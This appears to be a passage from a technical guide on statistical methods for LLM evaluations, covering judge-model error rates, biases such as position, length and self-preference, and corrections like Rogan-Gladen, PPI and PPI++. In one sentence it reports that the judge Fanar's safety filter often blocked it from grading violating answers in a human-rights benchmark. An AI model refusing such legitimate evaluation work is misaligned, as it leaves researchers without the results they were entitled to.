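The usual paired interval can be too narrow on small tests, just like the usual interval for one score. If two models get the same result on each of 30 questions, the estimated variance of the difference is zero and the interval has no width.

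*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* offers a Bayesian alternative. It gives each question two hidden numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, drawn from bell curves with a correlation of $\rho$. Model A is right when $a_i$ is positive, and model B when $b_i$ is. The centers of the curves are set so that the models' accuracies are $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. The prior treats all accuracies from 0 to 1, and all correlations from −1 to 1, as equally plausible. The computation has four steps:

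1. Draw 10,000 combinations of $\theta_A$, $\theta_B$ and $\rho$ from the prior.
2. Weight each combination by the probability it gives to the observed table of shared and separate successes.
3. Resample the combinations in proportion to their weights.
4. Take the middle 95% of the values of $\theta_A-\theta_B$.

The share of resampled combinations in which $\theta_A$ exceeds $\theta_B$ is the probability that A is the better model. A p-value can't provide this probability. For the 500-question example, an accurate calculation would give about 96%.

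In simulations with 3 to 100 questions, these intervals had close to the stated coverage, while the usual paired interval and the bootstrap had much lower coverage than stated on the smallest tests. As in the simulations for a single score, the true values came from the method's own prior, which favors the method.

Arawjo found that the method gets worse beyond about 125 questions. The likely cause is the sampling, not the statistical model. As the number of questions grows, fewer of the 10,000 random combinations fit the observed table. With 500 questions, only a few combinations would carry nearly all the weight, making the interval unreliable. Drawing more combinations or using a better sampling algorithm should fix this.

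Even on small tests, Arawjo prefers an interval by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction and then applies the usual paired formula with $N+2$ questions. If two models agree on all 30 questions, the interval is ±8.7 points. In Arawjo's simulations, which included deliberately lopsided patterns of disagreement, its coverage never fell below 90%. It had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than the Bayesian method, and was much faster to compute. On the same simulated comparisons, the bootstrap's coverage averaged 63% at 15 questions and 89% at 100, although on samples from real benchmarks it reached 95% by 80 questions.

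## What does an error-prone LLM judge do to a score?

The methods so far assume that the grader marks every answer correctly. When the grader is an LLM judge, its mistakes change what the score estimates. If each answer is either right or wrong, two numbers describe those mistakes. *Sensitivity* ($q_1$) is the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and *specificity* ($q_0$) is the probability that it rejects an incorrect one.

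Let $\theta$ be the model's true accuracy. The judge accepts a share $\theta q_1$ of answers correctly and a share $(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$ by mistake, so the expected score is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (1-q_0) + J\theta, \qquad J = q_1+q_0-1.$$

The factor $J$ is *Youden's J*, a standard summary of diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information, such as one that accepts everything. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which makes $J$ 0.6:

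| True accuracy | Correctly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 45% | 15% | 60% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 81% | 3% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |

The judge multiplies every true gap between models by $J$, so a gap of 40 points, between 50% and 90%, shrinks to 24 points. Weak models score too high and strong ones too low. The two kinds of mistake cancel only when a model's true accuracy is $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$, here 75%. An evaluator who checked this judge on such a model would find the score correct, and could wrongly conclude that the judge's other scores are correct too.

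The usual confidence interval doesn't account for the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge on 1,000 questions, 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracies. At all but a few of those accuracies, the interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value. When the true accuracy is 50%, the interval is about 60% ± 3 points, and its center is more than six standard errors from the true accuracy.

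Shrinkage also makes real differences harder to detect. If two models have true accuracies of 80% and 77%, this judge gives them expected scores of 78.0% and 76.2%. Detecting the 3-point gap with 80% power takes about 2,900 separate questions per model with a perfect grader and about 8,550 with this judge.

How far $J$ falls below 1 depends heavily on the task. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) compared four older OpenAI judges with human graders on school mathematics and easy science questions, and every judge had at least 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity. Judging open-ended work is harder. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on AI-written feedback about 366 faulty programs by high school students. The judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With such a judge, a model whose feedback was valid half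 the time would score over 85%.

### When the errors depend on the model

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two equally accurate models, their expected scores are equal. If its error rates differ between the models, it creates a gap where none exists:

$$p_A-p_B = \theta\,(q_{1A}-q_{1B}) + (1-\theta)(q_{0B}-q_{0A}).$$

Suppose models A and B are both 70% accurate, and the judge accepts 90% of each model's correct answers. It rejects 80% of A's wrong answers but only 60% of B's, perhaps because B's wrong answers are more persuasive. A's expected score is then 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%, and B's is 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%. More questions make this false lead look more certain:

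| Questions per model | Standard error of the gap | Expected z | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.5 points | 1.3 | 27% |
| 500 | 2.8 points | 2.1 | 56% |
| 2,000 | 1.4 points | 4.2 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 9.5 | Nearly 100% |

With a perfect grader, the last column would be 5% in every row. The test correctly detects that the judge accepts more of B's answers, but that does not mean B is more accurate.

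Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a judge's $J$ varies between the models being judged on MMLU-Pro. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, had values of 0.18 and 0.53. On mathematics questions, the differences in $J$ were small enough to be due to chance, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts still put the two models 4.6 points apart, when their true accuracies were 0.3 points apart in the opposite direction.

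Errors of this kind can also reorder a leaderboard. Lee and colleagues ranked six older chatbots by how often people preferred their answers on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, and again by an LLM judge's verdicts. They repeated this on 100 random selections of 90% of the comparisons. The raw verdicts of Gemini 3 Flash never reproduced the human ranking, while those of Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 7% of the selections and those of GPT-4.1 in 86%. If a judge's specificity and $J$ were the same for every chatbot, and $J$ were positive, its errors would compress the scores but keep their expected order. The 0% result therefore suggests that the judge's error rates differed between chatbots, although the selections overlap too heavily to count as 100 separate experiments.

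### Random noise

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer when run again. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, at temperature zero. Its verdict was the same in all ten runs for 40 prompts. On the other ten prompts, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time on average, which works out to 6.4% across all 50. The same model won overall in every run.

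How often a judge repeats its own verdict varies widely by judge and task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. In a spot check for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge called Luna repeated its earlier verdict on 71 of 82 items. The paper also tested Jev, a model that attaches a probability to each verdict. On a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once in five runs, always where the average probability was between 40% and 60%. Its accuracy varied by only about 0.4 points between runs.

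Noise in a judge's individual verdicts largely averages out over a benchmark, so it matters most when scores are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, had GPT-4o mini grade 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is small compared with the full range of scores but similar to the gaps between models ranked next to each other.

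Random judge errors still distort scores after averaging. An otherwise perfect judge that reverses 5% of its verdicts at random has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, so it shrinks every gap between scores by a tenth. A majority vote over repeated verdicts can reduce this shrinkage. If a judge accepts each wrong answer with a probability of 30%, independently on each run, the majority of five verdicts accepts it only 16% of the time. But if the judge accepts the same 30% of wrong answers on every run, the majority vote accepts them too.

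Judges in a jury often make errors for the same reason, so their votes are correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes in juries of Qwen3 judges, and 0.66 to 0.71 in juries of MiniMax judges. The design-effect formula for grouped questions makes five votes with a correlation of 0.95 equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes, and five with a correlation of 0.7 equivalent to about 1.3.

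### Systematic bias

Averaging over repeated runs does not remove a judge's bias. Position bias is a tendency to favor whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench at temperature zero and showed them each pair of answers in both orders. A judge without position bias would pick the first answer half the time. These are some of the deviations from 50%:

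| Judge | Deviation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points |

The two most biased judges were also highly repeatable, with a reliability above 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts on every run. Repeating the evaluation would therefore not reveal their bias. In the extreme case, a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but its verdicts would be useless because they wouldn't depend on which answer was better.

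Order can affect single verdicts even when the average deviation is small. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that MiniMax M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on another benchmark, LLMBar, when the order was reversed. The average deviation measures only a net preference, so changes in opposite directions cancel. The 14.7% includes changes in both directions, some of which may be random noise.

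The evidence on length bias is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the verdict, at most 0.011 for any of the 21 judges, which they contrast with the much larger effects reported in 2023. But that correlation doesn't isolate the effect of length, because longer answers may also differ in quality. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested the effect of length more directly by adding harmless padding to answers. Its measure of length bias was 0.55 for the tiny model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that handle images as well as text, found that some judges strongly favored a longer answer with the same meaning.

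Length bias can hide a real improvement or create the appearance of one. Arawjo constructed an example in which new style rules improve an AI system's written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also make it shorter. The judge favors longer feedback, and in a sample of 60 sessions the new version scores 0.08 points lower than the old one. If the judge had overrated both versions by the same amount, the bias would have canceled out.

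Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers. *MM-JudgeBias* found that judges tended to give their own answers higher average scores. This bias is a particular problem for leaderboards that include the judge or closely related models, because the judge's errors then depend on which model it is scoring.

Judges can also be systematically lenient. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether AI answers respect human rights, found that the judges Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. Fanar's ratio of missed violations to wrong flags was between 14 and 20 to one without worked examples in the prompt and about five to one with them. Fanar's safety filter often blocked it from judging the violating answers, so its results left out many of the cases the benchmark was meant to test.

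### What agreement with humans fails to guarantee

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample of answers. The simplest statistic is the share of verdicts that match, but some matches occur by chance. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of verdicts that match the human labels, and $p_e$ is the share that would match by luck alone, given how often the judge and the humans use each label. If both accept half the answers, chance agreement is 50%, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70.

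Norman and colleagues report a kappa of only about 0.48 for judges with 85% agreement on MT-Bench. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but that correction alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop. The agreement figure excludes comparisons that humans called ties, and the kappa probably includes them. Norman and colleagues also found that a judge's rank on one benchmark may not carry over to another. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise objectively correct answers.

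Even a high kappa on the right task does not make it safe to run significance tests on raw judge scores. Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups with no true difference, gave the judge a different bias for each group, varied its random noise, and counted how often standard tests found a significant difference. For right-or-wrong verdicts, higher kappa meant fewer false positives, but at a kappa of 0.81 the rate was still about 37% instead of 5%. For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that a common scale labels "almost perfect". This held for several agreement statistics, including a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more. The false positive rate returned to 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99.

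The reason is that noise lowers agreement but also hides bias. Suppose two models are equally good, and the true ratings of their answers have a standard deviation of 1. The judge rates one model 0.15 too high and the other 0.15 too low, and adds random noise to each rating. With 200 answers from each model, the results are:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Correlation with true ratings | Chance of a false positive |
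|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 85% |

Reducing the noise raises the correlation and shrinks the standard error, but the false gap of 0.3 stays the same and becomes easier to detect. The bias barely affects the correlation because it is small compared with the spread of the ratings. Arawjo found this pattern for continuous scores, where the risk kept rising with agreement. On a five-point scale, the pattern eventually reverses because rounding corrects most ratings when a judge has almost no noise and a bias of less than half a point. Right-or-wrong verdicts behave differently because bias can appear only as incorrect verdicts, which lower kappa.

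Arawjo also demonstrates the problem with 860 real essays by students learning English, on four topics. Trained human raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47), but the average scores of six LLM judges did (p = 0.0002), with significant differences in three of the six pairs of topics. Compared with the human raters, the judges overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06. A validation sample of 30 essays per topic gave a weighted kappa of 0.66, which counts as "substantial agreement" on the same kappa scale. The median kappa in 300 random redraws of that sample was 0.63, so the check would usually have reassured the researcher.

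Even a judge that matches the human labels on all 30 answers in a sample could be wrong on up to about 10% of all answers, by the rule of three. If those errors favored one model, they could create a false lead of several points. Arawjo therefore advises against running statistical tests on raw judge scores, however closely the judge agrees with humans, and instead uses the human labels to correct the scores.

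## How can human labels correct the judge's errors?

To correct a judge's score, an evaluator needs a *calibration set*, a sample of outputs that both humans and the judge have labeled. Comparing the two sets of labels shows how often the judge errs and in which direction. Several methods can turn that comparison into a corrected score, and they differ a good deal in precision.

Suppose a judge marks 5,000 of a model's answers and accepts 60% of them. Humans mark another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and the judge marks those too:

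| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans say correct | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Humans say incorrect | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7, so Youden's J is 0.6. The human marks alone give an estimate of 50% ± 6.9 points, and a correction is worth using only if it gives a narrower interval.

### Inverting the bias formula

The judge's expected score is $p=(1-q_0)+J\theta$, and solving for the true accuracy $\theta$ gives the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

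$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}} = \frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat J}.$$

The hats mark estimates, and both $\hat q_0$ and $\hat J$ come from the calibration set. Here the formula gives (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6, or 50%. It depends on three estimates ($\hat p$, $\hat q_0$ and $\hat q_1$), and each adds uncertainty. With $n$ answers that only the judge has marked, and $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ incorrect answers in the calibration set, the variance is approximately

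$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{RG}})=\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

The standard error is 4.7 points and the interval is ± 9.2 points, which is wider than the interval from the human marks alone. The calibration set accounts for 94% of the variance, so an unlimited number of judged answers would narrow the interval only to ± 8.9 points.

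Lee and colleagues recommend this estimator for LLM judges, with an interval that allows for small calibration sets. They add about two acceptances and two rejections to the judge's results, and one right and one wrong verdict to each row of the calibration table:

$$\tilde p=\frac{n\hat p+1.92}{n+3.84},\qquad \tilde q_0=\frac{m_0\hat q_0+1}{m_0+2},\qquad \tilde q_1=\frac{m_1\hat q_1+1}{m_1+2}.$$

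They put these values, and the enlarged sample sizes, into the two formulas above. A small term then shifts the center of the interval:

$$d=2\times1.96^2\left[\tilde\theta\,\frac{\tilde q_1(1-\tilde q_1)}{m_1+2}-(1-\tilde\theta)\,\frac{\tilde q_0(1-\tilde q_0)}{m_0+2}\right].$$

The 95% interval is $\tilde\theta+d$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, cut off at 0% and 100%. In the example it runs from 40.5% to 59.3%.

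In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, this interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every accuracy level. At some of those levels, the interval around the raw score almost never contained it. Lee and colleagues also estimated the win rates of six chatbots on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes on 10% of the comparisons for calibration. Over 100 random splits, coverage was between 95% and 99%, and the intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

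The same idea works for more than two grades. The evaluator estimates how often the judge gives each grade to answers that deserve a given grade, puts these rates in a table, and inverts the table. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible review scores and a judge that avoided the extreme scores. On average, the judge rated 312 papers "weak accept" when 250 deserved it. The correction reduced the average count to 265 but made its standard error about five times as large.

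### Choosing which labels to collect

The variance formula also shows which labels are most valuable. If the model is usually wrong, $(1-\theta)^2$ is large and most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity, so the evaluator should label more incorrect answers. Lee and colleagues propose a three-step procedure:

1. Collect a small pilot set, for example ten correct and ten incorrect answers, and estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from it.
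2. Compute the ratio of the judge's two error rates, $\kappa=(1-\tilde q_0)/(1-\tilde q_1)$.
3. Out of a total budget of $m$ labels, spend $m_1=m/\big[1+(1/\hat p-1)\sqrt{\kappa}\,\big]$ on correct answers and the rest on incorrect ones.

In the example, $\kappa$ is 3 and the rule gives a split of 93 correct answers and 107 incorrect ones, which barely changes the interval (± 9.1 points). The rule helps more when accuracy is far from 50%. If the model were only 10% accurate, this judge would accept 36% of its answers. The rule would then give 49 correct answers and 151 incorrect ones, and the interval would be ± 11.3 points, compared with ± 13.7 for an equal split. But human labels on 200 randomly chosen answers would give ± 4.2 points without any judge.

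The procedure can also be hard to carry out, because an evaluator can't choose answers by their true label before humans have marked them. It is feasible if the evaluator already has a collection of marked answers or can write wrong answers deliberately. Otherwise, humans have to keep marking until they find enough answers with the rarer label.

A calibration set with a chosen mix of correct and incorrect answers doesn't show how accurate the model is. This isn't a problem for Rogan-Gladen, which takes only the judge's error rates from the set. The methods below use the set to estimate the model's accuracy, so they require a random sample of the outputs under evaluation.

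### Subtracting the average error

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which appeared in the journal *Science* in 2023, does not estimate sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator measures the judge's average error on the calibration set and subtracts it from the judge's score. If $Y_j$ is the human mark on calibration answer $j$, $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's mark, and $m$ is the number of human labels, then

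$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}=\hat p-\frac1m\sum_{j}\big(\hat Y_j-Y_j\big).$$

In the example, the judge accepts 30 incorrect answers and rejects 10 correct ones. It therefore counts 20 too many of the 200 answers as correct, which raises its score by 10 percentage points. Subtracting this error from the judge's score of 60% gives a corrected accuracy of 50%.

Because the 5,000 judged answers and the 200 calibration answers are separate samples, their variances add up:

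$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}})=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y-Y)}{m}.$$

The judge's error is +1 on 15% of answers, −1 on 5% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. The human marks vary more, with a variance of 0.25, so 200 labels measure the judge's average error more precisely than they measure the model's accuracy. The interval is ± 6.2 points, compared with ± 6.9 from the human marks alone.

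PPI makes no assumption about the judge's errors. They may depend on an answer's length, style or topic, as long as the calibration set is a random sample. The same formula also works for partial credit and ratings.

### Weighting the judge by its usefulness

PPI can still do worse than human labels alone, because a poor judge's errors may vary more than the human marks. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

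$$\hat\theta_{\lambda}=\bar Y+\lambda\,\big(\hat p-\hat p_{\text{cal}}\big).$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share of calibration answers that humans mark correct, and $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ is the share that the judge accepts. The estimate starts from $\bar Y$ and uses the judge to adjust for a calibration set that wasn't typical. If the judge accepts a smaller share of the 5,000 answers than of the 200 calibration answers, the calibration set was probably a little too easy, and the estimate moves down. A weight of 0 leaves $\bar Y$ unchanged, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI.

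For any fixed weight, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda)=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m}+\lambda^2\,p(1-p)\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)-\frac{2\lambda}{m}\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\hat Y),$$

and the weight that minimizes it is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)}{(1+m/n)\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)}.$$

With right-or-wrong marks, the covariance divided by the variance is the share of judge-accepted answers that humans mark correct, minus the same share for judge-rejected answers. In the example, humans marked 90 of the 120 accepted answers correct (75%) and 10 of the 80 rejected ones (12.5%). The difference is 0.625, and dividing it by 1.04 gives a weight of 0.60, which shrinks the interval to ± 5.5 points.

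### Why Rogan-Gladen loses to the human labels

The Rogan-Gladen estimator looks like a different kind of method, but it has the same form. If the sensitivity and specificity come from the same random calibration set, its formula can be rewritten as

$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}}=\bar Y+\frac{1}{\hat J}\,\big(\hat p-\hat p_{\text{cal}}\big).$$

It is therefore a weighted estimate with $\lambda = 1/J$, or 1.67 here, when the best weight is 0.60. The difference shows up when the judge's acceptance rate is not the same in the two samples. The last column gives each method's estimate if the judge had accepted 58% of the 5,000 answers instead of 60%:

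| Method | Weight | 95% interval | Estimate if $\hat p$ = 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | ± 6.9 points | 50.0% |
| PPI++ | 0.60 | ± 5.5 points | 48.8% |
| PPI | 1 | ± 6.2 points | 48.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | ± 9.2 points | 46.7% |

A 2-point gap between the samples can arise because the 200 answers included too many correct ones or because the judge was unusually lenient on them. The judge shrinks differences in accuracy to 0.6 of their true size. Rogan-Gladen treats the whole gap as a difference in accuracy and so multiplies it by 1.67, even though most of the gap is chance. PPI++ adjusts the estimate only to the extent that the judge's verdicts predict the human ones.

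The variance is a parabola in the weight, with its minimum at $\lambda^*$. It returns to the human-only level at twice the best weight, here 1.20. Rogan-Gladen's weight is larger than that, so its variance is higher than that of the human labels alone. When judged answers are plentiful, Rogan-Gladen has the lower variance only if the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones exceeds one half, and in the example it is 0.375. For a model that is 50% accurate and a judge whose sensitivity equals its specificity, this condition requires both to be above about 85%. Lee and colleagues derived an equivalent condition and found that none of seven judges met it on a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons.

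Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, on large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect or worse than chance. This is because PPI's weight of 1 is closer to the best weight than Rogan-Gladen's weight of $1/J$. The best weight comes from a difference between two probabilities, so it can't be more than 1, while $1/J$ can't be less than 1. Chen and colleagues also proved that, for right-or-wrong marks, PPI++ has the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve from these data without further assumptions.

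Rogan-Gladen is still useful because it remains valid when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the answers under evaluation. It also lets evaluators reuse one calibration set for several models if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. PPI++ generally needs separate labels for each model, as Fiedler points out.

### The methods compared

Chen and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated evaluations of 2,000 answers. They varied the true accuracy from 10% to 90%, set the judge's sensitivity and specificity to 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and gave human labels to about 20, 100 or 200 of the answers. For each combination, they ran 1,000 simulations and computed 90% intervals on the log-odds scale.

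Intervals around the raw score usually missed the true accuracy. The corrected intervals had coverage near 90%, except that Rogan-Gladen's coverage was too high when labels were scarce. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals, a much bigger gain than in the worked example. The gain depends on the model's true accuracy. With 200 labels and the weakest judge, the variance formulas imply that PPI++ intervals are about 25% narrower if the model is 50% accurate and about 48% narrower if it is 10% accurate. At 10% accuracy, nearly all the human labels are the same, so they have little variance, but the judge still makes errors on 40% of answers. PPI gives those errors full weight, which makes its interval nearly twice as wide as the one from human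 labels alone.

They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena. Claude Opus 4 faced Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B in 414 to 494 comparisons each, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The researchers treated a random 10% of the votes as the calibration set, hid the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. The estimated values of J were low, from 0.14 to 0.46. Nominal 90% intervals gave these results:

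| Method | Coverage | Average total width |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | From 0% to nearly 100% | – |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 points |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ | Close to 90% | 27 to 30 points |

The raw score did well only when the judge's two kinds of error happened to cancel. Rogan-Gladen had perfect coverage because its interval was 96 points wide and excluded almost nothing. The comparison leaves out an interval based on the human votes alone. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set would have given an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. PPI++ was the best of the corrections, but with judges this weak and so few labels, it gained nothing over the human votes alone.

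PPI++ is no longer always optimal when the judge gives ratings, because its single weight assumes a straight-line relationship between those ratings and the human scores. If judge ratings of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to average human scores of 1, 2 and 9, a straight line fits badly. Chen and colleagues simulated cases like this and got narrower intervals by estimating the average human score for each rating separately. The PPI and PPI++ intervals were wider but still had the right coverage.

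### Designing the calibration set

The worked example assumed that humans marked a random sample. If they had chosen answers that looked suspicious, the judge's average error on those answers could be quite different from its error on the rest. Arawjo therefore recommends drawing the sample by computer, separately for each model or condition, and labelling at least 30 outputs for each.

The evaluator must also keep the calibration set separate from any data used to improve the judge. If the evaluator rewrites the judge's prompt until its mistakes on 30 labelled answers disappear, the judge's average error will be near zero on those 30 but not on the other answers, so a correction based on the 30 will be too small. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments as a violation and recommends reserving a separate set of labelled answers for tuning.

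All these methods treat the human label as the truth. If the human raters are lenient, the corrected score will be too high. Lee and colleagues assume that the raters agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. Arawjo advises researchers to report how they combined the ratings and how well the raters agreed.

### Choosing the weight with few labels

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that PPI++ is never less precise than human labels alone, but this guarantee holds only for large samples because the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the calibration set. In the worked example, the estimated weight would typically be off by about 0.06 with 200 labels and about 0.18 with 20. Errors of that size have only a modest effect on the corrected score, because the variance changes slowly near its minimum, but they can cancel the small benefit of using a poor judge. The standard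 interval is also too narrow because it doesn't account for error in the estimated weight.

Arawjo's package evalstats stabilizes the weight in four steps:

1. Compute the PPI++ weight $\hat\lambda$ from the labelled outputs and limit it to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Resample the labelled outputs 800 times, recompute the weight each time, and record the share $\tau$ of resamples in which it is at least 0.5.
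3. Combine the two, with $m$ human labels, as
$$\lambda=\frac{m}{m+20}\,\hat\lambda+\frac{20}{m+20}\,\tau.$$
4. Add $r^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat\lambda)$ to the variance of the corrected score, where $r$ is the difference between the judge's average on the unlabelled outputs and its average on the labelled ones.

If 20 labels give an estimated weight of 0.6, and 70% of resamples give a weight of at least 0.5, the final weight is 0.65. With 200 labels, the original estimate counts for 91% of the final weight.

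Arawjo first tried pulling the weight toward a fixed value. Pulling it toward 0 made too little use of a good judge, and pulling it toward 1 relied too much on a bad one. The share $\tau$ instead moves toward 1 when the labels consistently favor the judge and toward 0 when they don't. Using $\tau$ is a rule of thumb, because the probability that the judge deserves at least half the weight is not an estimate of the weight itself. Arawjo also tested cross-fitting, which estimates the weight on one part of the labelled data and applies it to another. Cross-fitting brought the false positive rate slightly closer to 5% under random labelling but produced wider intervals.

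### Comparing two models

In a paired comparison, the evaluator applies the same formula to differences. Let $D$ be the difference between two models' human scores on one question, and $\hat D$ the difference between their judge scores. The corrected gap is

$$\bar D_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\left(\bar{\hat D}_{\text{unlabelled}}-\bar{\hat D}_{\text{labelled}}\right).$$

If the judge overrates both models equally, the error cancels in the difference between their scores. If it favors one model, the judged differences will be too large or too small. The formula estimates this error by comparing the judge's differences with the human ones on the labelled questions, then subtracts it. Humans have to mark both models' answers to each of these questions, since a difference needs both marks.

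In Arawjo's example of written feedback, the judge's preference for length hid a true improvement of 1.5 points. Human labels for 15 of the 60 sessions gave a corrected improvement of 1.43 points (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32). The evaluator did not need to know that length was the cause. For right-or-wrong marks, evalstats has no PPI version of McNemar's test, so it gets the p-value from a corrected paired t-test, which divides the corrected gap by its standard error. For partial credit and ratings, it uses a corrected Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

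### Tests based on ranks

Researchers often analyze ratings with tests that use only the order of the scores. PPI doesn't apply directly to these tests because it corrects averages of separate scores, and a rank depends on every other score in the sample. For example, an answer ranked 40th out of 1,000 might rank 2nd in a labelled subset of 50.

Arawjo's solution is to replace the ranks with a probability that has the same meaning in a sample of any size. The Mann-Whitney test, which compares two independent groups, becomes a test of

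$$\Pr(A>B)+\tfrac12\Pr(A=B)-\tfrac12,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are scores drawn at random from the two groups. The value is zero if neither group tends to score higher. The evaluator computes it from the human scores, from the judge's scores on the same labelled answers, and from the judge's scores on the unlabelled ones, and combines the three with a weight as before. The weight comes from a resampling method in *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024), which recomputes all three values many times to see how closely the human and judge results move together.

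The corresponding quantity for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired scores, is the probability that the average of two randomly chosen differences is positive. For three or more groups, the Kruskal-Wallis test becomes a set of Mann-Whitney probabilities, one for each pair of groups. The Friedman test needs no new quantity because it ranks the conditions within each question, so removing other questions doesn't change those ranks.

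Arawjo simulated nine corrected tests, including t-tests and analysis of variance, in 2,046 scenarios with no true difference and varying judge bias and noise. With randomly chosen labels, every test had an average false positive rate between 4.4% and 5.3%, compared with 15% to 17% when the same tests used raw judge scores. Each test's highest rate in any scenario was between 10% and 12.5%. Each scenario's rate came from only 200 simulations, so chance alone would push the highest of 2,046 rates to about 11%.

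On real judge data, the corrected tests had false-positive rates of 4.3% to 5.9%, compared with 57% to 97% for the uncorrected tests. Arawjo made this comparison deliberately harsh by having a different judge score each group of identical items, so any difference between the judges looked like a difference between the groups. The corrected tests also had more power than tests that used only the human labels. For a fairly small true difference of 0.3 standard deviations, power rose from 23% to 48% for the paired t-test and from 15% to 33% for the Wilcoxon test.

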